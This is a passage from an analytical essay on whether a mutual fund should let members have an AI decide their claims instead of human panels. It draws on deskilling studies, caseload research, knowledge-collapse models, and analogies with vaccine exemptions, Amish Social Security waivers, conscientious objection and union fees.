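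The result is very sensitive to the size of the first group. If 2,000 members had wanted an AI, 8,000 claims would have remained and nobody else would have left. If 2,001 had wanted one, 7,999 claims would have remained and 1,000 more members would have left. That would have reduced the total to 6,999, another 1,000 would have left, and the panels would have ended with 5,999 claims, just below the floor. The one extra opt-out would have removed 2,001 claims. In the original example, no individual dissenter could have stopped the cascade by staying, but 500 together could have.

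The timing of the other members' departures matters just as much. If the first 1,000 followers waited until fewer than 7,500 claims remained, the cascade would never start. Members might leave because costs or published error rates had risen, or because neighbours told them how quickly the AI paid. Meincke and colleagues found that people who had seen the AI's advice had a weaker preference for a human adviser, so curiosity could lead some members to leave too. But nobody has measured how many members of a group like the fund would follow others out.

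The example also assumes that departures never make the panels more attractive. If the fund kept all 200 panel members, the remaining claimants might wait less. Some dissenting members want an AI only because the panels are slow, and they might then come back, which would partly reverse the loss of claims.

The floor of 6,000 claims is also invented. If it were 5,000, the panels would survive all 4,500 departures, while a floor of 7,600 would make them fail as soon as the dissenting members left, without any cascade. A sharp floor is a simplification too, because panels with 5,999 claims would hardly be worse than panels with 6,000, and their skill would more likely decline gradually.

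### Doctors who work alongside an AI

The best-known evidence that AI can weaken human judgment comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on four Polish centres that began using AI to detect polyps in late 2021. The 19 doctors had an average of 27.6 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Once the centres had AI, the doctors used it on some days and worked without it on others.

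The researchers' main analysis covered only colonoscopies done without AI. They measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. The rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before the AI arrived to 22.4% of 648 in the three months after, a difference of 6.0 percentage points (95% CI 1.6 to 10.5). Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who rely on AI become less motivated, focused and responsible when working without it.

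The doctors weren't short of practice, however. Colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, mainly because Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. The study therefore can't show what happens when people judge fewer cases. The doctors might also have missed more adenomas because they were busier, rather than because of AI. Even with the AI switched on, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, which hints that something else about those months lowered detection. Venet Osmani, an expert in clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also warned against concluding that AI alone had caused the fall.

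Apart from the Polish result, *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no direct evidence that clinicians perform worse without AI after getting used to it.

A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They recorded how often each doctor found a polyp at least 5 mm across:

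| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they used it. Neither group's rate after the AI differed significantly from its rate before, so the trial showed no lasting harm or training effect. Some of the inexperienced doctors did very few examinations in the last phase (one did only 14), so a modest effect could have gone undetected.

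Pedersen and colleagues suggest that a difference in timing could reconcile the two results. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. The fall in Poland may therefore reflect a temporary lapse in attention, which seems more plausible than doctors with decades of experience forgetting within three months how to recognise an adenoma.

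AI might even train people. Pedersen and colleagues describe a three-year study by Okumura and others in which doctors' unaided detection rates did not fall after AI was introduced, and those who were already good at finding adenomas improved faster. But the doctors might have improved over those three years without AI.

None of the three studies closely matches an opt-out, because the fund's panels wouldn't use the AI but would just stop hearing some claims. The Polish study is more relevant to a fund whose panels consult AI on some claims and decide others alone, which could happen even if no member opted out. In that case, AI might change the way people judge as well as the quality of their judgment. Jabarian and Henkel found that recruiters gave AI-interviewed applicants higher interview scores but relied more on standardised tests when deciding whom to hire.

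### How many cases a judge needs

Radiology comes closer to the fund's problem because some countries set a minimum number of mammograms a reader must interpret, which is in effect a capacity floor for one person. *A machine learning model based on readers' characteristics to predict their performances* gives the minimums as 960 over two years in the United States, 2,000 a year in Australia and 5,000 a year in European countries. The European minimum is about ten times the American one, so regulators don't agree on how much practice a reader needs.

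Research hasn't settled the matter either. Some of the studies that paper cites found that readers who interpret more cases detect more cancers, several found no relationship, and one found a nonlinear one. Results also conflict on how well high-volume readers avoid false alarms.

Very large caseloads may do harm too. *A survey by the European Society of Breast Imaging on radiologists' preferences* describes a Norwegian study in which readers performed best at 4,000 to 10,000 mammograms a year. Those who read more than 10,000 tended to miss more cancers, possibly because of fatigue and time pressure. A European guideline group recommends reading between 3,500 and 11,000 a year.

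The effect of losing cases therefore depends on how many a reader starts with. In Norway, two radiologists read each screening mammogram, and *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* considers replacing one of them with AI, which would halve radiologists' screen-reading. A radiologist who reads 16,000 mammograms a year would drop to 8,000, well inside the best range, while one who reads 6,000 would drop to 3,000, below the recommended minimum. These figures don't apply to the fund, since reading a mammogram takes 30 to 60 seconds and a hearing lasts hours, but the effect on its panel members could also depend on their starting caseload. Going from 150 claims to 112 could help them if they were overworked and harm them if they were barely in practice.

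A study of Israeli judges offers some evidence that a smaller caseload can help. In 2012, Israel appointed six senior registrars in two of its six magistrates' court districts, for reasons unrelated to the judges' performance. This substantially reduced each judge's civil caseload in those districts. *Manna from Heaven for Judges* (Engel and Weinshall, 2020) compared these judges with judges elsewhere and found that those with fewer cases put more resources into resolving each one. Plaintiffs also won more often and recovered a larger share of what they claimed.

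More effort per case probably improves decisions, although a higher success rate for plaintiffs doesn't prove that the judges decided more accurately. If the fund's panels rush, opt-outs could give them time to read the medical notes properly. Members who still used the panels would then benefit, at least until the panels had too few claims to stay in practice.

American appeals courts experienced the opposite change after 2001, when a surge of immigration appeals raised the caseload of the federal Second and Ninth Circuits by 40%. Both began overturning fewer lower-court decisions in unrelated civil cases. *Appellate Courts and Caseload Pressure* found that judges in the Ninth Circuit dissented less, while the Second Circuit reversed fewer decisions and took longer. It also found that the Ninth Circuit handled the pressure better overall. How well a group's judges cope with a change in caseload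 may therefore depend as much on its procedures and habits as on the number of cases.

### Economic models of knowledge erosion

In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (2026), the economists Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar model how people who each make a sensible choice to use AI could together reduce what they know. They separate general knowledge, such as how a disease works, from knowledge of a particular case, such as one patient's symptoms. A good decision needs both. When people work on their own case, they also add a little to the general knowledge everybody shares, but they don't consider that benefit to others when deciding how hard to work.

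In the model, AI supplies knowledge of the particular case, so people have less reason to make an effort and add less to the shared stock of knowledge. The panels are similar in one respect. When they decide a claim, they give one member a ruling and add a little to the fund's understanding of hardship. If an AI decides the claim instead, the member still gets a ruling, but the panels learn nothing.

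General knowledge also goes out of date as the world changes. The model tracks the stock with this formula, in slightly simplified form:

next year's stock = 1 ÷ [1 ÷ (this year's stock + new learning) + rate of change]

The stock measures how precisely people know the general facts. Suppose it stands at 4, panels add 2 a year and the rate of change is 1/12. Then 1 ÷ (4 + 2) is 1/6, adding 1/12 gives 1/4, and next year's stock is the inverse of that, which is 4 again. If a quarter of the claims leave and panels add only 1.5 a year, the stock gradually settles at about 3.56, which is 11% lower. If 45% of claims leave, as in the cascade, it settles at about 3.12, or 22% lower. With these invented figures, the fund would lose a smaller share of its knowledge than of its claims, and there would be no sudden collapse.

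For collapse to occur, a smaller stock of shared knowledge must also make people try less hard, which shrinks the stock again. Whether this spiral starts depends on the elasticity of effort, the percentage by which effort falls when its payoff falls by 1%. Acemoglu and colleagues show that a community with very little knowledge can collapse completely only if this elasticity is above 4. At exactly 4, a 10% fall in the payoff would reduce effort by about 34% (1 − 0.9⁴).

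With an elasticity above 4 and AI below a certain level of accuracy, a community keeps a high stock of shared knowledge if it starts with enough, and otherwise loses all of it. Above that level of accuracy, every community loses all its shared knowledge. With an elasticity below 4, more accurate AI still lowers the stock but doesn't cause this total loss. The model also implies that more accurate AI can eventually leave people worse off, because the loss of general knowledge outweighs the benefit of better advice.

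Acemoglu and colleagues describe their analysis as purely theoretical, and they note that professional standards can make effort less elastic, for example by requiring a minimum number of years of medical training. The fund's rules could work similarly. A panel that must read the whole file and give reasons can't easily cut its effort by a third when AI becomes more attractive. Claimants who opt out don't judge claims, so their departure reduces the number of claims panels hear but not the effort panels put into each one. A spiral could still start if fewer members volunteered for panels that seemed to be in decline.

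Some of the model's other assumptions are also questionable. The basic version assumes that AI creates no general knowledge of its own. Acemoglu and colleagues relax this assumption for fields such as formal proof, where a computer can check the AI's work, and some knowledge then always survives. Judgments about hardship are harder to check. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model has no overlapping generations. He argues that including older people who pass on what they know would change its central results about stability. In the fund, retired panel members could teach new ones, provided the fund still recruited some.

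That condition also matters in a model by Ide (2025), which Acemoglu and colleagues summarise. In it, firms that automate entry-level work can slow long-run growth, because novices no longer learn from experts on the job. *The Capability Transfer* describes a third model, by Caosun and Aral, in which whoever decides how much AI a worker uses weighs faster work now against the erosion of a skill that the AI's usefulness partly depends on. That model covers one worker in isolation, so it can't show how one member's choice affects the others.

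The AI's design may matter too. In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues model AI systems that pool people's beliefs and feed them back to them. In their model, replacing several specialised local systems with a single global one makes people learn less about at least one thing. An AI trained on the fund's own decisions might therefore damage the fund's shared standards less than a general one serving every insurer.

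*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026), a separate paper from the one on professional expertise, points out that nobody has measured the crucial elasticity. The closest real-world evidence it discusses comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers publicly answer one another's questions. In the six months after ChatGPT's release, the number of questions there fell by about a quarter relative to comparable platforms and to regions with restricted access to ChatGPT.

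This resembles what would happen to the panels. Each programmer who asks a chatbot gets an answer, but other programmers can't find it. Kallel and El Louadi add that the discussion may just have moved to private chats and company wikis, where researchers can't count it. Programmers may also spend the time they save on harder problems and share what they learn. If that happened widely enough, they argue, the model's central mechanism would fail. The fund's panels might likewise use the time they save on simple claims to write better reasons for difficult ones.

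### What choosing an AI reveals

Opt-outs can also harm individual members through what others infer from them. Jabarian and Reshidi model this in *Choice as Signal*, summarised in Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring*, using the Philippine hiring experiment, in which most applicants who had a choice took the AI interviewer. Applicants tend to pick the interviewer with whom they expect to look stronger, so employers can infer something about their confidence and ability from the choice.

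In the model, the effect of offering a choice depends on what each side knows:

- If employers ignore the choice, applicants gain and employers lose, because employers hire more people overall, including more poor matches.
- If employers use the choice and applicants don't realise it, employers hire more accurately. Strong applicants gain and weak ones lose.
- If both sides know that the choice counts, employers and strong applicants gain slightly. Weak applicants are still worse off than if the employer had assigned interviewers at random.

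In the simulations, combining human and AI screening gave the best overall results. The experiment provided real choices, hiring decisions and records of who stayed in the job, but the gains and losses in the three cases come from the model.

Something similar could happen in the fund. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 claims are doubtful, and half of these claimants choose the AI because they think it is easier to fool. Then 500 of the 2,500 claims before the AI are doubtful (20%), compared with 500 of the 7,500 before the panels (about 7%). An official who knew only that a member had chosen the AI would have reason to think her claim three times as likely to be doubtful as one before a panel. Suspicion would then fall on the 2,000 dissenting members with sound claims, including those who only wanted privacy.

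Some members who prefer the AI might go back to the panels to avoid looking dishonest. The panels would keep more claims, but the fund could no longer assume that members who stayed were content. A member with a genuine claim and poor paperwork would have the most to lose, since choosing the AI might make her look dishonest and a panel might doubt her anyway. The fund has less reason than an employer to draw conclusions from a member's choice, because it has enough money for every valid claim and can judge each one on its evidence, but its officials might still do so.

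### How far the evidence supports the fund

None of these studies followed a group whose members could leave its human judges for an AI. But if some costs are fixed, the cost per claim must rise when human judges hear fewer claims, and a universal good is by definition lost when some members opt out. The payroll research fairly directly supports the worry about recruits, though employers hire for their own reasons, whereas the fund can choose to keep training people.

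The fund would have to infer almost everything about how hearing fewer cases affects skill. The Polish study examined working alongside AI rather than hearing fewer cases, and the Norwegian trial suggests that any harm may be temporary. The research on caseloads makes it plausible that judges can have too few cases or too many. These studies give the fund no basis for setting a minimum of 6,000 claims or for assuming that 2,000 contented members would follow the dissenters. But the fund couldn't rule out a cascade, since the models show how one could happen.

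The fund could learn more from its own records. Some panel members probably hear 80 claims a year and others 150, and appeals overturn some of their decisions. If those who hear 80 make no more mistakes on similar claims than those who hear 150, the panels could probably hear many fewer claims without losing their skill. If they make far more, the fund would have its first real evidence that opt-outs could harm the members who stay.

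## Opt-out rules that limit the damage

The fund has options between banning AI decisions and offering them to everyone. It could limit the number of opt-outs, ask members who opt out for something in return, or keep its panels in practice some other way. Any such rule has to respect the dissenting members, leave the panels enough practice, avoid skewing the mix of claims they hear, and share the burdens fairly. None of the six designs below does well on all four counts.

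| Design | Respects the dissenting member? | Keeps enough practice? | Avoids a skewed mix? | Shares burdens fairly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap filled by lottery | Only if she wins a place | Yes, if the cap is low enough | Only with separate quotas | Equal chances, unequal results |
| Levy on AI decisions | Yes, if she can afford it | Only if the money buys practice | No | Yes, if it matches the cost |
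| Service on a panel | Yes, if she has the time | Spreads it more thinly | No | Harder on carers and sick people |
| Some kinds of claim only | Depends on her claim | Yes, if enough claims remain | No | Not to those with excluded claims |
| Parallel judging | Yes, if her file stays private | Probably | Yes | Yes, if AI users share the cost |
| Suspension near the capacity floor | Until opt-outs close | Yes, if the warning comes in time | No | Favours those who leave early |

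### A cap filled by lottery

Suppose the fund allows 2,000 opt-outs a year and all 2,500 dissenting members apply. A lottery gives each applicant an 80% chance of opting out. The panels keep 8,000 claims. The first contented members would opt out too only if fewer than 8,000 remained, so the cascade never starts.

A panel decides the claims of the 500 members who lose the draw. It errs in 14% of claims, while the AI would err in 10%. That means 20 extra wrong decisions a year (500 × 0.04), compared with 100 if the fund let no one opt out.

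The cap also protects the panels if the fund has misjudged its members, because followers also need one of the capped places. But more applicants would then lose the draw. If the AI were much faster than the panels and 4,600 members applied, 2,600 would lose, and the extra wrong decisions would rise to 104.

With a fresh draw every year, about 20 of the original 2,500 applicants would lose three times in a row. The fund could prevent this by giving losers priority the following year, so that each applicant went to a panel one year in five.

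Giubilini (2019), in *An Argument for Compulsory Vaccination*, considers a similar lottery, which would exempt perhaps 2% of the population from vaccination without endangering everyone else's protection. He would accept it only if people also accepted a lottery that exempted a few winners from tax, and he suspects most wouldn't. The fund's lottery is easier to defend because 7,500 members don't want to enter it. Nearly every taxpayer would enter a tax lottery, so the winners would get something the losers also wanted.

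A lottery doesn't correct the mix of claims. If the 2,500 applications cover 2,000 simple claims and 500 hard ones, the winners remove about 1,600 simple and 400 hard claims from the panels' work, and the share of hard claims rises from 60% to 70%. Separate quotas of 800 simple and 1,200 hard claims would hold that share at about 63%, but 1,200 applicants with simple claims would miss out while 700 places for hard claims stayed empty.

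### Money or service in return

With the fund's earlier costs, 2,000 opt-outs would raise the cost of each panel claim from $70 to $77.50. A $30 levy on each AI decision would raise $60,000 and bring the cost back to $70.

Whether the levy makes up for a missing claim depends on what the money can buy. Giubilini rejects letting people pay a tax instead of being vaccinated, because it wouldn't guarantee that enough others got vaccinated. He argues that a tax for the police is different because it pays the salaries that attract recruits. The fund could likewise use the levy to train and pay panel members, but they would still need claims to judge.

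The size of the levy matters too. *Liberty, Fairness, and the “Contribution Model” for Nonmedical Vaccine Exemption Policies* distinguishes a penalty for refusing vaccination from a contribution that produces a roughly equivalent benefit. A $30 levy is a contribution because it covers the opted-out member's share of the costs, whereas $300 would mainly punish members for wanting an AI. Even $30 is a lot for someone who is behind on the rent, so the fund might scale the levy to income.

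Members who opt out could instead contribute time by serving on the panels whose judgment they declined. This can reduce the practice that experienced panel members get. With 8,000 claims a year and three people on each panel, 200 regular members would each help decide 120 claims. If the 2,000 members who opted out each sat on three hearings a year, each regular would help decide only 90.

Service would therefore work better for a fund that wants many members to understand judging than for one that needs a core of experts. Claimants may also dislike being judged by someone who wouldn't trust a panel with her own claim. The fund could avoid both problems by asking members who opt out to keep records or check the AI's rulings instead.

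### Opt-outs for some kinds of claim

The fund could allow AI decisions on dental bills and keep panels for claims that depend on hardship. Bambauer and Risch's respondents cared about the kind of decision being made, so this split might satisfy many members. If all 4,000 simple claims went to the AI, the panels would still have 6,000 hard ones, which is the capacity floor in the earlier example.

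But the panels would then hear only hard claims, leaving beginners no easy ones to learn on. The rule would also refuse some of the members with the best reasons for opting out. For example, a member who doesn't want her neighbours to discuss her miscarriage gains little from being allowed to have an AI decide her dental claims.

The fund could instead let members opt out only if they have a particular reason, such as privacy or a previous conflict with a panel member, whatever the type of claim. That would probably remove fewer claims, but someone would have to judge the reasons. If the panels judged them, a member who feared a hostile panel would have to ask that same panel for permission to avoid it.

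### Parallel judging

Under parallel judging, the AI decides the claim and a human panel judges the same file for practice, without seeing the AI's ruling. Every dissenting member can have an AI decision, and the panels still see the full range of claims. By comparing the rulings, the fund would also learn where its panels and the AI disagree.

At $40 a hearing, repeating all 2,500 claims would cost $100,000 a year, but a sample might be enough. If the cascade had left the panels with 5,500 real claims, adding 500 practice claims would bring their caseload to 6,000 and cost $20,000.

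People may learn less from practice rulings than from real ones, because nobody's rent depends on the result and nobody appeals. Panel members whose rulings never count might also feel less responsible, as Budzyń and colleagues suspected of doctors used to AI. A member who chose the AI to keep her file from her neighbours loses that privacy if they read it for practice, so the panels would need anonymous files, old claims or volunteers.

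Even excellent practice would preserve the panels' skill but not their authority, because practice rulings don't settle claims. Panels have authority when members accept that their rulings settle a claim and hold them responsible for the result. If an AI decided every claim for ten years while panels practised alongside it, the panels would have the skill to take over if it failed, but members might not defer to judges whose rulings they had never had to accept. Members would also have learned what counts as hardship from the AI's rulings, since those decided who got paid.

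Parallel judging is therefore much more useful to a fund that wants a backup for its AI than to one that wants to govern itself. The fund could give the panels some authority by letting them overturn the AI, but then the member would no longer have the AI decision she asked for.

### Suspending opt-outs near the floor

A cap of 2,000 turns away 500 members while the panels still have 2,000 more claims than they need. The fund could instead allow every opt-out until the panels neared the capacity floor. In *Conscientious Objection to Vaccination*, Clarke, Giubilini and Walker (2017) propose a more gradual limit on vaccine refusal. Objectors would owe society a contribution that would grow as refusals began to threaten herd immunity, the protection unvaccinated people get when enough others are immune. The contribution could eventually become so heavy that refusing was impossible in practice.

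If the fund suspended opt-outs at 6,500 claims, all 2,500 dissenting members could have an AI decision, and the first 1,000 followers would leave too. The panels would stay above their floor, but the suspension would stop another 1,000 members from leaving who had been content at the start and now wanted to go. Half as many members lose the draw under the cap, because the cap keeps the panels busy enough that nobody wants to follow.

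Members who expected a suspension might also rush to opt out before it came. And the warning could come too late. Giubilini notes that people often discover that vaccination has fallen below the safe level only when infections rise. In the same way, the fund might notice that its panels had lost their skill only when appeals overturned more of their rulings. The fund would do better to test panel members regularly on old claims and suspend opt-outs when their scores began to fall.

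### Vaccination exemptions

American states require vaccinations for school, and most let parents refuse for non-medical reasons. Herd immunity, like the panels' ability to take over from an AI, requires a minimum level of participation. For measles, about 95% of people need to be immune.

Vaccine exemptions have tended to become more common where they are easy to get. *Liberty, Fairness, and the “Contribution Model”* reports that the exemption rate rose from 1.3% to 2.8% in California and from 3.4% to 6.4% in Oregon between the 2005–06 and 2012–13 school years. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), in *Vaccination Coverage and Exemptions among Kindergartners*, put the national rate among kindergartners at 4.2% in 2025–26, up from 3.6% a year earlier. The Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *New CDC data shows increase in vaccine exemptions and less vaccine coverage*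 (2026) attributes the national increase since 2019–20 entirely to non-medical exemptions.

Over the same period, the share of kindergartners vaccinated against measles fell from 95.2% to 92.4%. *Measles Update* (Parkinson, 2026) reports 6,039 confirmed measles cases and nine deaths in the United States by 24 November 2026. A week earlier, the country had lost the measles elimination status it had held since 2000.

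About 280,000 kindergartners had no record of completing their measles vaccination, but only about 155,000 had an exemption from any vaccine, so at least 125,000 had neither. A fund that counted only its approved opt-outs could similarly overlook members who had stopped filing claims.

National averages also hide local gaps. The Pan American Health Organization wants 95% vaccination coverage in every community, according to Xinhua's *U.S., Mexico, Bolivia lose measles elimination status* (2026). In some Michigan schools, only 30% to 40% of pupils are vaccinated. Similarly, the fund could have 8,000 panel claims overall but almost none in one branch, so it might need a cap for each branch.

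Michigan tried to reduce vaccine exemptions by making them less convenient. Starting in 2015, parents who wanted one had to attend an education session at a health department. Exemptions fell by 32%, then rose by 26% by 2018, according to the American Academy of Pediatrics. Officials had suspected that some parents signed waivers only because it was easier than getting a child vaccinated, and the initial drop fits that suspicion.

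But the sessions seem to have persuaded hardly anyone. Michigan Public's *Michigan found a way to reduce school vaccine waivers. Until it backfired* (2026) quotes the medical director of two counties that issued 10,000 waivers in ten years. He believes the sessions changed one or two people's minds, and says parents' hostility made the sessions unsafe for nurses. When one of his counties moved the course online, waivers rose no faster than in the rest of the state. The fund could use a short information session to discourage careless requests, but it shouldn't expect to change the minds of firm dissenters or to keep the number of requests down for long.

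Abolishing exemptions has had a larger effect. In four states that ended non-medical exemptions, total exemptions fell by 3.2 percentage points within three years compared with states that kept them, according to a study described in Contemporary Pediatrics (2025). Navin and Largent, in *Improving Nonmedical Vaccine Exemption Policies*, nevertheless argue for making exemptions burdensome rather than abolishing them. The contribution-model paper objects that this protects liberty at the expense of fairness, because some people still contribute nothing.

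The fund has a weaker case for abolishing opt-outs than a state has for abolishing vaccine exemptions, because an unvaccinated child can infect a baby, while a member who uses an AI only gives the panels less practice.

### The Amish and Social Security

The Amish, a Christian community who believe in caring for their own members, can avoid paying into Social Security, the American public pension system. The Social Security Administration's *Are members of religious groups exempt from paying Social Security taxes?* sets out the main conditions:

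- The applicant belongs to a recognised religious sect that conscientiously opposes insurance.
- The sect has provided food, shelter and medical care for its dependent members continuously since 31 December 1950.
- The applicant has never received Social Security benefits or been entitled to them.

Applicants also give up all future benefits. The Internal Revenue Service's *Form 4029* requires them to tell the agency within 60 days if they leave the group or stop following its teachings.

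Under these rules, officials mostly don't have to judge anyone's sincerity. They can check a sect's history, and an applicant who gives up a pension has shown that she isn't just trying to save on tax. The 1950 date stops people from founding a new sect to get the exemption. The community's care for its own members takes the place of contributions, since it covers needs that Social Security would otherwise meet.

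The exemption has grown mainly through acts of Congress. At first it covered only self-employed people, and in 1982 the Supreme Court refused to extend it to an Amish employer and his Amish workers. Congress later added employees, but only when they and their employer both belong to such a sect (Casemine's text of *26 U.S.C. § 3127*), so an Amish carpenter who works for an outside builder still pays the tax.

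A dissenting member of the fund couldn't meet conditions like these, because people who trust AI have no sect and no record going back to 1950. The fund could more easily copy the waiver, by letting members use the AI if they gave up the right to appeal to a panel. That would stop them from relying on judges they had declined to support. But an AI that errs in 10% of claims would then leave some sick members with no remedy, which is a harsh consequence for preferring a different decision-maker.

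### Conscientious objectors

Countries with conscription have often let pacifists do civilian work instead of fighting. In the Second World War, about 12,000 Americans did so in forestry, hospitals and similar jobs. Objectors who do such work contribute labor in place of military service, so they can't fairly be accused of leaving all the sacrifice to others.

Giubilini thinks alternative service works for armies because a country at war needs only a fraction of its people to fight and has plenty of useful work for the rest. Measles vaccination needs nearly everyone, so nothing else an objector could do would be equivalent. The fund is closer to the army case because it needs only 6,000 of 10,000 claims.

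Sincerity has been harder to handle. American law required conscientious objection to arise from religious training and belief, but the Supreme Court read this broadly in 1965 and extended it to deeply held moral and ethical beliefs by 1970. Vaccine exemptions may be widening in the same way. Florida's health officials have proposed extending the state's religious exemption to sincerely held moral or ethical beliefs, according to the Public Health Communications Collaborative's *Record vaccine exemption rates fuel debate about school vaccination requirements*.

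In 1977, West Germany let most conscripts refuse military service by written declaration, with no examination of their conscience. Applications rose sharply, and the Federal Constitutional Court suspended the law within months and struck it down in 1978. From 1984, most objectors again faced no oral hearing, but their civilian service lasted 20 months, compared with 15 in the army. Their willingness to serve a third longer counted as evidence of sincerity.

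The fund has less need for such a test. A pacifist asks for an exemption on grounds of conscience, but a member who wants an AI because it pays faster already has a good reason. If places ran short, an extra burden would favour members with time or money to spare, as well as those who cared most. A lottery would at least give a busy carer and a retired enthusiast the same chance.

### Union fees

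An American union that represents a workplace must also represent employees who don't join. Many unions used to charge these workers an agency fee. In 1977, the Supreme Court let public-sector unions charge non-members for bargaining, but not for political activity those workers opposed. Mark Janus, who worked for the state of Illinois, paid about $45 a month, or 78% of full dues. He objected that bargaining with a government is itself political. In 2018, the Court ruled 5–4 that such fees violated public employees' freedom of speech.

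Those employees can now decline to pay but still keep the union's representation. Even a worker who values the union has a financial reason to leave, much like the fund's former panel member, whose first choice is to be the only person exempt from the rule. Free opt-outs can therefore attract people who don't dissent. The constitutional ruling wouldn't bind a private fund, but the objection behind it could still apply. The fund could fairly ask members who prefer AI to pay for training panels, but not for a campaign against AI.

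Under another arrangement in federal labour law, members of religions that have traditionally opposed unions may have to pay the equivalent of union dues to a charity instead. If they later ask the union to pursue a grievance for them, it can charge them the reasonable cost. The fund could similarly let members who opted out appeal to a panel for a fee, which would be kinder than requiring them to waive appeals.

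The religious test is less worth copying. A federal appeals court held in 1990 that it unconstitutionally favoured some believers over others, because workers with the same objection got no exemption if they didn't belong to a suitable church. A rule that recognised only established groups of AI supporters would be just as arbitrary towards members who dissent on their own.

### Goods that no opt-out can preserve

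All six designs protect threshold goods, but none can preserve a universal good, such as every member being answerable to the same human judges. Even if a cap allowed only one opt-out, that one would end it. A levy would only compensate the other members for the loss, and parallel judging would give them a panel that the departing member didn't answer to. If the fund's right protects this good, the fund has to refuse every opt-out.

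The dissenting member can reply that a good this fragile may not justify compulsion. If one person's dental claim can destroy it, the other 9,999 members are asking her to give up her choice so that they can say nobody was exempt. They are partly responsible for their loss, since they chose to value unanimity. If that loss were enough to bind her, any majority could bind any minority by caring enough about doing things together.

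She can add that unanimity, like some of Réaume's participatory goods, means little if the fund has to force it. Long-standing institutions have also survived exemptions that might have seemed fatal. American defendants can waive a jury trial if the prosecutor and the judge agree, and juries still decide cases.

The fund's best answer is to insist on human judgment in fewer cases. It could require a human panel, with no exceptions, when it accuses a member of fraud or wants to expel her, and allow opt-outs for ordinary claims. Equal answerability matters little for a dental bill, but it matters a great deal in these serious cases. If the treasurer were accused and could choose a different judge from everyone else, other members would have good reason to object. A member might never face such a hearing, so the requirement would be a very small burden for most dissenting members.
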